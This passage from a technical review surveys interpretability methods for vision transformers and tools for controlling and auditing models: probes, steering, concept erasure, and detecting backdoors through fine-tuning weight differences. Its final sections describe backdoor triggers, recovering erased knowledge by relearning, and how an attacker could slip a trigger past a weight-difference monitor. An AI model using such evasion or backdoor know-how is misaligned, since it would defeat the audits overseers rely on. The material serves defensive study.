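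This division fits much of the evidence. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its parts have to be learned, while MLPs already have neurons. Attention heads tend to have several roles each, and several heads share some of the computations found with VPD. The prediction for attention is the least certain, because VPD's results there come from the four-layer model, while He and colleagues have applied their small attention heads to Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire develops both block-sparse featurizers and parameter decomposition, so Balsam is not neutral. Balsam also thinks parameter decomposition may eventually explain the whole network, as some of Goodfire's researchers expect.

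## Do the findings hold in vision models?

Most of the comparisons so far used language models. Vision models are a useful second test because many have the same attention blocks, MLPs and residual stream but very different inputs and outputs.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 tokens with 32-pixel patches, or 196 with 16-pixel patches. Most of these models add a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that patches have no fixed vocabulary. Researchers therefore can't multiply a feature's reading direction by every token's embedding to list the tokens that activate it, as they do in language models.

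The outputs also differ. Some vision models score each class in a fixed list. CLIP instead learned to turn images and their captions into similar vectors, called embeddings. It can classify an image "zero-shot" (without training on the classes) by finding the class name whose embedding is most similar to the image's. DINOv2 learned from images alone and outputs only an embedding.

In convolutional networks, channels are the equivalent of neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each channel separately, so channels form a privileged basis. The main CODEC results described earlier come from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, while the results below come from transformers.

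### Features of the residual stream

Kim, Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary image classifier in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They annotated about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. Features for colours and lines were common in early layers, and features for objects and their parts were common in later ones. Some early features depend on how the model divides the image into patches. For example, one responds to L-shaped corners only when they line up with the patch grid.

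In blind ratings, people found the features in every layer easier to interpret than the "neurons". These neurons seem to be coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the result is weak evidence about the neurons inside MLPs.

Kim and colleagues then linked the features into a residual replacement model. It leaves out the attention and MLP blocks and estimates how much a feature u in one layer affects the output through a feature d in the next:

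importance(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′)

Here m is the score of the chosen class minus the average score over all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u. They follow only the residual stream because hundreds of patches can attend to one another, and a graph of all those links would be too large to read. They also average each feature over the patches, which shrinks the graph further but removes the information about where in the image the feature was active.

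A circuit consists of the k most important features in the last layer, the k features in the previous layer with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the first layer. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contains, from early to late layers, features for green, features for round shapes and round fruit, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths.

The table shows the faithfulness of these circuits, averaged over values of k. The corrected gradients remove or rescale some paths in the backward pass, much as RelP does in language models.

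| Parts of the circuit | Classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| SAE features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| SAE features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| "Neurons", corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The choice of gradient matters a lot here, as it did for neuron circuits in Llama. The large gap between features and "neurons" has the same weakness as the ratings.

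Kim and colleagues also used the circuits to correct a model. Training pictures of freight cars often contain graffiti, so the classifier had learned to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. For each of seven classes known to have this kind of problem, they examined the circuit for a single image, identified the misleading feature and removed it. They measured how well the model distinguished real members of the class from images containing only the misleading cue. This score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while overall accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). A method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917.

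This is good evidence that features of the state can support a specific correction, although the researchers already knew which classes to examine. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits don't explain how attention and the MLPs turn one layer's features into the next layer's.

### How sparse are vision models?

*Prisma* is an open-source toolkit that includes dictionaries for every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches. For each dictionary, the table gives the active features per token, variance explained, and loss recovered. Loss recovered is 100% if replacing a vector with its reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged, and 0% if it raises the loss as much as setting the vector to zero.

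| Layer | SAE, residual stream | SAE, MLP output | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,111 / 98.6% / 99.2% | 604 / 98.7% / 99.5% | 768 / 96% / 94.7% |
| 3rd | 718 / 90.6% / 96.3% | 1,800 / 98.0% / 99.4% | 1,024 / 93% / 83.9% |
| 5th | 2,068 / 98.0% / 99.7% | 1,901 / 98.1% / 99.6% | 512 / 76% / 96.8% |
| 7th | 1,718 / 98.2% / 99.9% | 1,598 / 98.3% / 99.8% | 1,024 / 94% / 98.4% |
| 11th | 1,293 / 98.4% / 100.8% | 788 / 98.1% / 101.5% | 1,024 / 97% / 94.0% |

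For comparison, Joseph and colleagues cite SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 12 to 74 active features per token. They suggest that images may contain more information than text, or that each patch has to carry more because an image has only 50 tokens here, while a text can have 1,024. They also note that the training methods were developed for language.

The strength of the sparsity penalty probably explains part of the difference. Most of these SAEs explain about 98% of the variance, far more than the 65% that Templeton and colleagues accepted for Claude 3 Sonnet. In the third layer, an SAE with a penalty five times as strong had 718 active features and still explained 90.6%. SAEs for the class token alone explained 84% to 96% with 64 active features. But Joseph and colleagues found polysemantic features even in dictionaries limited to 64 or 128 active features.

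Some values exceed 100%, which means that the reconstruction lowered the loss, perhaps by removing noise. But the original model's loss was 6.762, barely better than the 6.908 from assigning equal probability to 1,000 classes. CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, and that step seems to be missing from this evaluation. If so, the loss could improve slightly without the model classifying any more images correctly.

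The table can't show whether SAEs or transcoders are better, because the two used different sparsity rules and numbers of active features. It again shows that reconstruction error is a poor predictor of the effect on the model, since the fifth-layer transcoder explains much less variance than the third-layer one but recovers more of the loss.

### Replacing all the MLPs

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaced all 12 MLPs of CLIP ViT-B/32 with transcoders at once. This is a harder test than replacing one, but zero-shot accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%.

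That result is much better than the one for the 18-layer language model described earlier, whose cross-layer transcoder kept the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. But the tasks are very different. Ding and colleagues tested CLIP on simple icons, and it only had to choose from a limited list of abstract concepts, such as "angry". The top answer also changed for about 10% of the images, but accuracy fell only slightly because some of these changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

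The transcoders weren't very sparse either. Each had 1,024 active features per token, although the residual stream has only 768 dimensions and the original MLP has 3,072 neurons. A natural baseline would be to keep the 1,024 strongest neurons in each MLP and remove the rest.

Ding and colleagues used the transcoders to trace how CLIP recognizes abstract concepts, such as "angry", which it recognizes through a feature for fire. When they added strong noise to the features that carried half of a circuit's estimated influence, the probability of the right answer fell about sevenfold. Noise in random features had a far smaller effect. The circuits alone were not enough to restore the right answer, which also required 3% to 4% of the strongly active features outside them.

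In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained sparser dictionaries for CLIP, including some limited to 128 active features per layer. On average, these explained 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. They worked better with 16-pixel patches than with 32-pixel ones, perhaps because a smaller patch contains less to describe. Accuracy held up, and sometimes improved, when the researchers replaced only the later MLPs for all tokens, or the MLPs in all layers for the class token alone. Neither test replaced the MLPs in all layers for every token.

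To measure how much layer i contributes to a cross-layer transcoder's prediction ŷ for a later layer, Chatzoudis and colleagues project its contribution c_i onto the total:

score_i = (c_i · ŷ) / ‖ŷ‖²

If two layers contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), the total is (3, 4) and the scores are 0.36 and 0.64. For patches, most of the score came from the layer being predicted, so ordinary transcoders might do nearly as well. For the class token, the score was spread over many earlier layers. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 layers roughly preserved the model's accuracy at the final layer, while removing the highest-scoring layer reduced it substantially.

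These tests show which layers the transcoder relies on, but the original model may take more steps, as in the Copenhagen example.

### A matched comparison in an image generator

*Prisma*'s results can't be used to rank SAEs and transcoders, but *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compared them under nearly identical conditions. The study used FLUX.1, a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image over several steps. Most of the work was on a version that takes four steps. The model's early blocks keep separate residual streams for the image and the prompt, and the streams exchange information through attention.

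In three of these blocks, Mazur and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders for both streams at several levels of sparsity. Both kinds of dictionary also received the current step as an input, and they differed only in their training objective. In all six combinations of block and stream, the transcoders' error was similar to or slightly lower than that of SAEs with the same number of active features.

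This is the cleanest comparison of the two methods in vision, and it favours transcoders a little more than the conflicting results from language models do. Since transcoders have the harder task, even a tie is a good result for them. But the comparison doesn't measure how the errors change the finished image.

The researchers then used transcoders to build attribution graphs. Averaged over 20 target features in the image stream, the prompt's share of the influence in these graphs fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Interventions confirmed this change. Suppressing the prompt's cat features in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. The graphs are far from complete, since features accounted for only 46% of the input to a typical image feature and error nodes accounted for 30%.

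Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph helps to choose features for steering. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. They suppressed the image feature for red along with three features from the prompt's stream. They compared several ways of choosing those three, using eight prompts with 30 images each.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
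|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that are often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference between 82.1% and 76.7% could be due to chance. The graph's main advantage was destroying fewer objects, but it still destroyed far more than suppressing the red feature alone did. An SAE could have supplied features for every choice except the last.

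### Attention heads that read text

CLIP can read text in images, so it may classify a cat as a goose if someone writes "Goose" on the photo. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for such errors.

Their transcoder has a separate encoder for each head, so that every feature belongs to one head. A shared decoder combines the features to predict the attention block's output. They trained it on the last fifth of the layers and used two scores to find heads that read text:

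- The clarity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature. It is low for text features, because a watermark and a shop sign can appear in otherwise unrelated images.
- The text attribution score measures whether more attention to the patches with text would strengthen a feature.

For the text attribution score, let a_j be the attention to token j, and let g_j measure how well the information copied from that token matches the feature. The feature's activation is b = Σ a_j g_j. Raising token j's pre-softmax attention score changes b at the rate a_j (g_j − b). Suppose a text patch and an object patch each receive half the attention, with g = 4 for the text and g = 0 for the object. Then b is 2, and the rates are +1 for the text and −1 for the object.

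Liu and colleagues averaged each score over a head's features and selected the heads with extreme averages. In those heads, they made the class token attend only to itself, so that it received nothing from the patches. The table gives the average accuracy of five CLIP models on ordinary images and on three sets of images with misleading text. Dyslexify is an earlier method that uses attention weights and labelled images to find the heads.

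| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The defence clearly works, though the Disentangling and PAINT datasets have only 171 and 110 images. It may not need a separate encoder for each head. With the same total number of features, a single dictionary for all the heads had lower reconstruction error and, when used with the text attribution score, recovered slightly more accuracy in both models tested. A simple gradient score with no dictionary ranked the heads better than text attribution did. Separate encoders helped only with the clarity score, which has the advantage of not needing images with added text.

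The features of the single dictionary were spread over many heads. This fits the evidence from language models that several heads often share a role. The intervention acts on whole heads, and the dictionary only helps to select them.

The selected heads don't necessarily read words. In the smallest model, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words, and a blank border identified many of the same heads. Some of them may therefore respond to borders in general.

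### Splitting weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) decomposes weights in language and vision models. The method ranks directions in a weight matrix by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move along a direction.

Averaging curvature over many inputs can separate general mechanisms from memorized examples. Suppose a network uses one direction on all of 1,000 inputs, with a curvature of 1 on each, so the average is 1. Another direction that the network uses only to memorize one input might have a curvature of 50 on that input and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.05. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized examples first.

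Computing the curvature of every combination of weights is impractical for large models, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For a matrix W, it works as follows:

- Collect the vectors a that enter W and the gradients g of the loss with respect to its output. Average their products to get A = E[a aᵀ] and G = E[g gᵀ].
- Find the perpendicular directions v_j that diagonalize A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and the directions u_i that diagonalize G, with eigenvalues λ_i.
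- Write W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.
- Rank the parts by λ_i μ_j, their estimated curvature, and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total.

If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for A and 3 and 0.1 for G, the four products are 12, 3, 0.4 and 0.1. The first part alone has 77% of the total curvature, so a threshold of 75% would remove the other three.

Each part has rank one, like a VPD component. But K-FAC doesn't select for parts that only a few inputs need. If the 2×2 identity matrix receives (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, A has equal eigenvalues, so it doesn't favour the axes over the diagonals. K-FAC's directions are also perpendicular, so in two dimensions it can't give each of five overlapping features its own reading direction. Still, K-FAC needs no training, only statistics from a sample of data, which makes it practical for much larger models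 than VPD has decomposed.

Merullo and colleagues trained a transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. The model could learn those labels only by memorizing them. They then edited the MLPs in the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature, and compared the result with SVD.

| Measure | Original | SVD | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the memorized wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
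| Gives the true label for those images | 10.5% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 67.8% | 71.7% |

The edit removed most of the memorization and improved the model's accuracy on new images. The model had also learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly once the memorized labels were gone.

In the language model OLMo-2 7B, editing three MLPs with K-FAC reduced word-for-word recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% on memorized passages from the training data, and to 16.1% on a separate set of memorized historical quotations. SVD did about as well, with 3.0% and 17.5%. A method trained to forget specific passages reduced recitation to 6.0% on the training passages but only to 60.0% on the quotations.

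Editing degraded the language model more than the vision model. The language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 20%. It kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual recall and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

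The difference probably reflects what the models had memorized. Random labels are useless for classifying new images, so making a model forget them can only help. In a language model, rarely used directions also seem to support facts and arithmetic. The vision result therefore shows that curvature can isolate artificial memorization, but not that an ordinary vision model could lose its low-curvature weights without harm. For both models, the researchers used known memorized examples to choose which layers to edit.

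### Comparisons still missing in vision

None of these studies compares MLP activations with MLP outputs as parts of a circuit, the comparison that favoured neurons most in language models. Kim and colleagues' baseline is not a substitute for that comparison. Results on channels in convolutional networks give some evidence that units after a nonlinearity are useful, but they don't show how many MLP neurons a vision transformer needs for one prediction.

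VPD and ASPD have no counterpart in vision models either. Merullo and colleagues split weights by curvature, but they don't test whether each input needs only a few of the parts or compare those parts with transcoder features. Their comparison of reasoning, factual recall and arithmetic covers only language models.

The studies also lack a control with random weights, like the one Heap and colleagues used for language models. This control would be particularly useful for early features. Colours and edges are already present in the pixels, so an SAE might find features for them even in an untrained network.

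## Which choice helps to control and audit a model?

Someone deploying a model may need to detect one kind of text, change one behaviour, or check what a round of fine-tuning did. For these jobs, a decomposition has to compete with simpler tools that don't explain how the model works.

### Detecting a concept

The simplest detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations using labelled examples. The usual version, logistic regression, learns a single direction in the residual stream and needs no decomposition. An SAE could improve on it when labels are few or unreliable, because if its dictionary already has a feature for the concept, the probe only has to find that feature.

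Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Most of the experiments used the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They built an SAE probe in three steps:

- Run the SAE on every training text.
- Keep the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between the two classes.
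- Train logistic regression on those features alone.

With many kinds of probe to try, one will look best on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on separate validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured it on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The other options included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

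With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when only 5% of the examples were positive. The researchers also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on mislabelled training data and found no advantage.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature does not respond to the French phrase. Templeton and colleagues found many features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to a concept in several languages, but you can't tell from a feature's English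 description whether it is one of them.

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, not only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading the whole text.

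Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons do about as well as transcoder features on such tasks, so the choice of what to decompose seems to matter little when labels already exist. SAEs should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, and *Position* (2025) argues for using them to discover unknown concepts rather than detect known ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues found mislabelled sentences in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labelled as correct, and most of those sentences did contain errors. For 1,000 sentences, they compared the dataset's labels with the majority classification from three language models, and 25% of the labels differed.

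On the mislabelled sentences, this feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy on the whole corrected dataset, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right, which weakens this evidence in its favour. Logistic regression also flagged many of the same errors once the researchers thought to look. The SAE's advantage here was mostly convenience, since its features came with descriptions and examples that someone could browse.

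### Steering with activations or with weight changes

To steer a model, one usually adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream while the model runs:

r′ = r + αv

Here α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average state on texts that show the wanted behaviour minus the average state on texts that don't. Alternatively, one can fine-tune the model on the behaviour, compute the weight difference ΔW = W_tuned − W_base, and add any multiple of ΔW to the original weights.

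The two methods are closely related because changing a weight matrix by ΔW adds ΔW x to the layer's output, which acts like a steering vector that depends on the input x. For this reason, *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues) treats steering and fine-tuning as one family of weight updates. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives conditions under which steering can reproduce a weight change to first order.

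A weight change can affect only the inputs that use a behaviour, while a constant steering vector affects every input. In the two-neuron network, suppose fine-tuning changes what neuron 1 writes from (0, 2) to (0, 3) per unit of activation. The change adds (0, 1) when the first coordinate of the state is 1, and (0, 3) when it is 3. A steering vector equal to the average, (0, 2), is wrong for both. If the first coordinate is negative, neuron 1 is off and the weight change does nothing, but the steering vector still adds (0, 2).

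Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn weight changes into steering vectors. They fine-tune a model separately for each behaviour k and write the combined weights as W_base + Σ s_k ΔW_k. The steering vector for behaviour k is then the average, over many prompts, of

∂r/∂s_k at s = 0

which is the rate at which the state moves as one begins to add that weight change. The approximation error grows with the square of the strength and with the curvature of the layers in between.

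The test covered three small models and three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. For each of the eight combinations of styles, including no style, the models wrote 100 answers. Trained classifiers then checked the answers for each style. The table shows how often the requested styles appeared.

| Method | What it changes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the weight differences | Weights in every layer | 78.2% |
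| First-order steering | State at one layer | 42.6% |
| First-order steering with trained corrections for combined styles | State at one layer | 46.4% |
| Best other steering method | State at one layer | 30.3% |
| Difference between average states | State at one layer | 27.4% |

In the first row, the weight-based method changed every layer and the others changed only one, so the row doesn't show that weights are a better place to intervene. The lower rows are a fairer comparison. They suggest that steering vectors based on the effect of fine-tuning work better than those based on average activations, at least for these styles. But most of the advantage comes from one model. With the trained corrections, first-order steering beat the best alternative by 39.3 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 3.3 on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Gemma-4-E2B. First-order steering also requires fine-tuning the model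 beforehand, so part of its advantage may come from the extra training rather than from using weights. The classifiers also don't measure whether the answers are still correct.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a result in the other direction. The researchers tried to reproduce the improvement that image and video generators get from reinforcement learning. On the video model Wan2.1, steering vectors recovered 111.9% of the improvement, while a low-rank copy of the weight update recovered 69.7%. In a separate comparison, a LoRA of the same size as the steering vectors had no detectable advantage over them. For this kind of training, the useful effect of the weight change may be nearly the same for every input, in which case a constant vector should work well.

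Gradients can also improve steering without fine-tuning. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, point out that a few tokens can dominate an average of activations. They weight the examples using influence functions, which combine gradients with the curvature of the loss to estimate how much each example matters. The resulting vectors were better than earlier activation-based ones at reducing toxicity, introducing chosen objects and increasing truthfulness, with little loss of quality. Olmo and colleagues similarly found that choosing SAE features with gradients gives directions with stronger effects on average.

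None of these experiments tested steering with individual weight components. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their hand edit only with LoRA, not with a steering vector.

### Features with no fixed effect

A feature's description usually comes from the text that activates it, so it may not predict what happens when someone changes the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests this directly by removing one SAE feature at a time from the state after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in up to 64 contexts. Each removal changes the scores of all the words in the vocabulary, and the test measures whether these changes point the same way in every context.

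They expected features that stand for a fixed piece of information, such as the country France, to behave differently from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. To find candidates for the first kind, they looked for features that can change which country the model assigns to a city. For the second kind, they looked for features that were active in nearly every example of a task that involves copying, applying a rule or translating a word.

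Across three types of SAE, 10,632 country features had enough data for the test, and only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. Depending on the type of SAE, 14% to 36% had effects that varied within a small number of dimensions, and most of the rest had no clear pattern. Of the 239 operation features, counted separately for each task and SAE, three had a consistent direction.

These features still matter to the model, although no fixed vector could reproduce their effect. In a task where the model has to find the label that a prompt assigns to certain words, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

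One should expect this for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to make different words more likely each time. A neuron or a weight component with the same role would too. The result therefore shows a limit on using constant vectors to steer operations such as copying, more than a fault of SAEs. The country features are more of a problem for SAEs, since people often assume that such a feature can serve as a simple control. But the study covers one layer of one model, and it tested removing features, whereas steering usually strengthens them.

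### Removing knowledge from the weights

An intervention on activations works only while someone applies it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it, so removing dangerous knowledge from a model with public weights requires changing the weights.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, combine a dictionary of layer writes with weight editing. Their method, PISCES, relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of the vectors its neurons write. An SAE trained on those outputs can therefore also split up the vectors:

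- Find SAE features that promote words related to the concept, such as Harry Potter, and check them by hand.
- Run the SAE's encoder on each neuron's write vector.
- Select the neurons whose vectors strongly activate one of these features.
- Set those features to negative values, rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

If a neuron writes both a Harry Potter direction and a London direction, the edit should remove the first and keep the second. Deleting the whole neuron would remove both.

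The researchers tested PISCES on 11 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. RMU and ELM are fine-tuning methods, and MEMIT edits individual facts in the weights. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned each edited model on texts about the concept that left out the answers to the test questions. If the model could then answer the questions again, it had probably kept the knowledge in some form. All values are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

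| Model | Method | Concept | Related topics | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost the same before relearning, but relearning undoes nearly all of RMU's effect. PISCES is clearly more resistant, though about two-thirds of the original accuracy still comes back. On Gemma, MEMIT resists relearning about as well as PISCES but does far more damage to related knowledge.

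How well PISCES works depends on the dictionary. It worked well for golf and baseball, where the SAE had clear features, and worse for uranium, where it didn't. Editing more features for a concept also tended to lower the model's general knowledge scores, probably because every rebuilt vector adds some reconstruction error.

In a follow-up, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions as well as open ones. PISCES showed a more serious weakness here. It did poorly on multiple choice, so they left it out of their main comparison. PISCES selects features by the words they promote, so it may stop a model from generating an answer that the model can still select from a list.

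Suslik and colleagues also suspected that earlier methods had missed knowledge in the token embeddings. The embedding of "Hogwarts" contains information about Harry Potter before any MLP runs. Their method, EMBER, factorizes the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share, and subtracts the directions that belong to the target concept. It changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

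They combined EMBER with three methods that edit MLPs. Two of these are CRISP, which fine-tunes the model to suppress SAE features for the concept, and SNMF, which finds groups of neurons that activate together on the concept and edits their weights. The table gives Llama's multiple-choice accuracy, averaged over 18 concepts. Guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Concept after erasure | Concept after relearning | Related topics |
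|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 84.4% | – | 92.4% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% |

RMU alone reduces the model's accuracy to chance, but relearning restores it to 70%. An auditor who tested only the edited model would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. Editing the embeddings as well prevents much of the recovery, so a decomposition that leaves out the embedding matrices, as VPD's did, may miss some of the stored knowledge.

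Editing neuron groups and embeddings together resisted relearning best, and the model regained only about six points. This is some evidence for editing knowledge in neurons, but SNMF edits selected weights directly while CRISP fine-tunes the model, and that difference could matter more than the choice between neurons and SAE features. The combined edit also lowered accuracy on related topics by 16 points. EMBER edited only English tokens, so the concept may still be accessible in other languages.

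### Finding what fine-tuning changed

An auditor often has the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning might have added a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model ignore its safety training.

One activation-based approach is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for the activations of both versions, and look for features that only the new version uses. Like an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder can miss a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the text used to train the crosscoder, even though the model's weights contain the backdoor.

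Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weight difference between the two versions. For the output matrix of each attention block and each MLP, they compute

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

using singular value decomposition, and keep the 20 output directions u_i with the largest σ_i. While the model runs, their monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. An input that falls outside the range seen so far raises an alarm. Although the weights supply the directions, the monitor still measures activations.

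False alarms become rarer as the number of inputs grows. If the inputs are all of the same kind, the newest of n inputs has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, since one input may set records on several directions.

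In nine experiments with backdoored models, the monitor caught 93% to 100% of the inputs that contained a trigger and raised false alarms on less than 1% of harmless inputs. Its results varied more on three models that had been through unlearning, where it detected 36% to 95% of questions on supposedly forgotten topics. Steering along the same directions also restored some of the forgotten knowledge, which fits the relearning results above.

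These rates apply to the first time a trigger appears. After an alarm, the monitor expands its range to include the new value, so it might miss the same trigger the next time. An attacker could also cause the monitor to miss a trigger by using it while the monitor is still learning what is normal.

Zhong and Raghunathan compared weights with activations in a case study of one backdoored model. Principal component analysis of the activations separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. One direction from the weight difference in an early layer separated the two groups cleanly. This is good evidence for using weights when examples of the behaviour are rare. But the case study didn't include a crosscoder or an SAE trained on the backdoored model, so it doesn't show how those methods compare with weight differences.

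They also cite a benchmark in which the F1 score of SAEs fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when only 1% of the examples were positive, and that of principal component analysis fell from 0.695 to 0.038. Part of that drop comes from how F1 is calculated. A detector that catches 70% of positive examples and wrongly flags 30% of the others has an F1 score of 0.70 on balanced data, but only about 0.04 when 1% of the examples are positive, even though it tells the two apart equally well in both cases. A detector for rare behaviour therefore needs a very low false alarm rate.

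The method can also suggest what a model learned. The largest directions for three public chat models suggested training on mathematics problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The training data for one of the models, OLMo, are public, and the researchers found matching examples there. Nobody had prepared these models for the test. However, the largest changes are not necessarily the most dangerous, and a backdoor that required only a small change could fall outside the top 20 directions. The method also needs the earlier version of the model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

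### Safety labels and safety tests

Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for deception, power-seeking, backdoors in code and biological weapons. Changing these features affected the model's output, but they warned against reading much into the existence of such features. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, and that representation may be active whenever a character lies. A monitor that detects the deception feature may therefore not show that the model itself is lying.

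To show that a decomposition helps with a safety task, researchers have to test it on that task. Kantamneni and colleagues list a few cases where SAEs helped. In one, ablating SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, when there were few labelled examples. Writing regular expressions is harmless, but this result is better evidence that SAEs are useful for control than a feature with an alarming label is. PISCES has passed comparable tests on erasure, and the monitor based on weight differences has passed them on planted backdoors.

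These tests don't rank the options, because none of them compares residual stream features, neurons, gradients and weight differences on the same hidden behaviour. A useful test of a deception feature would compare it with an ordinary probe on answers in which the model had actually deceived someone. Both would get the same number of labelled examples and the same limit on false alarms.
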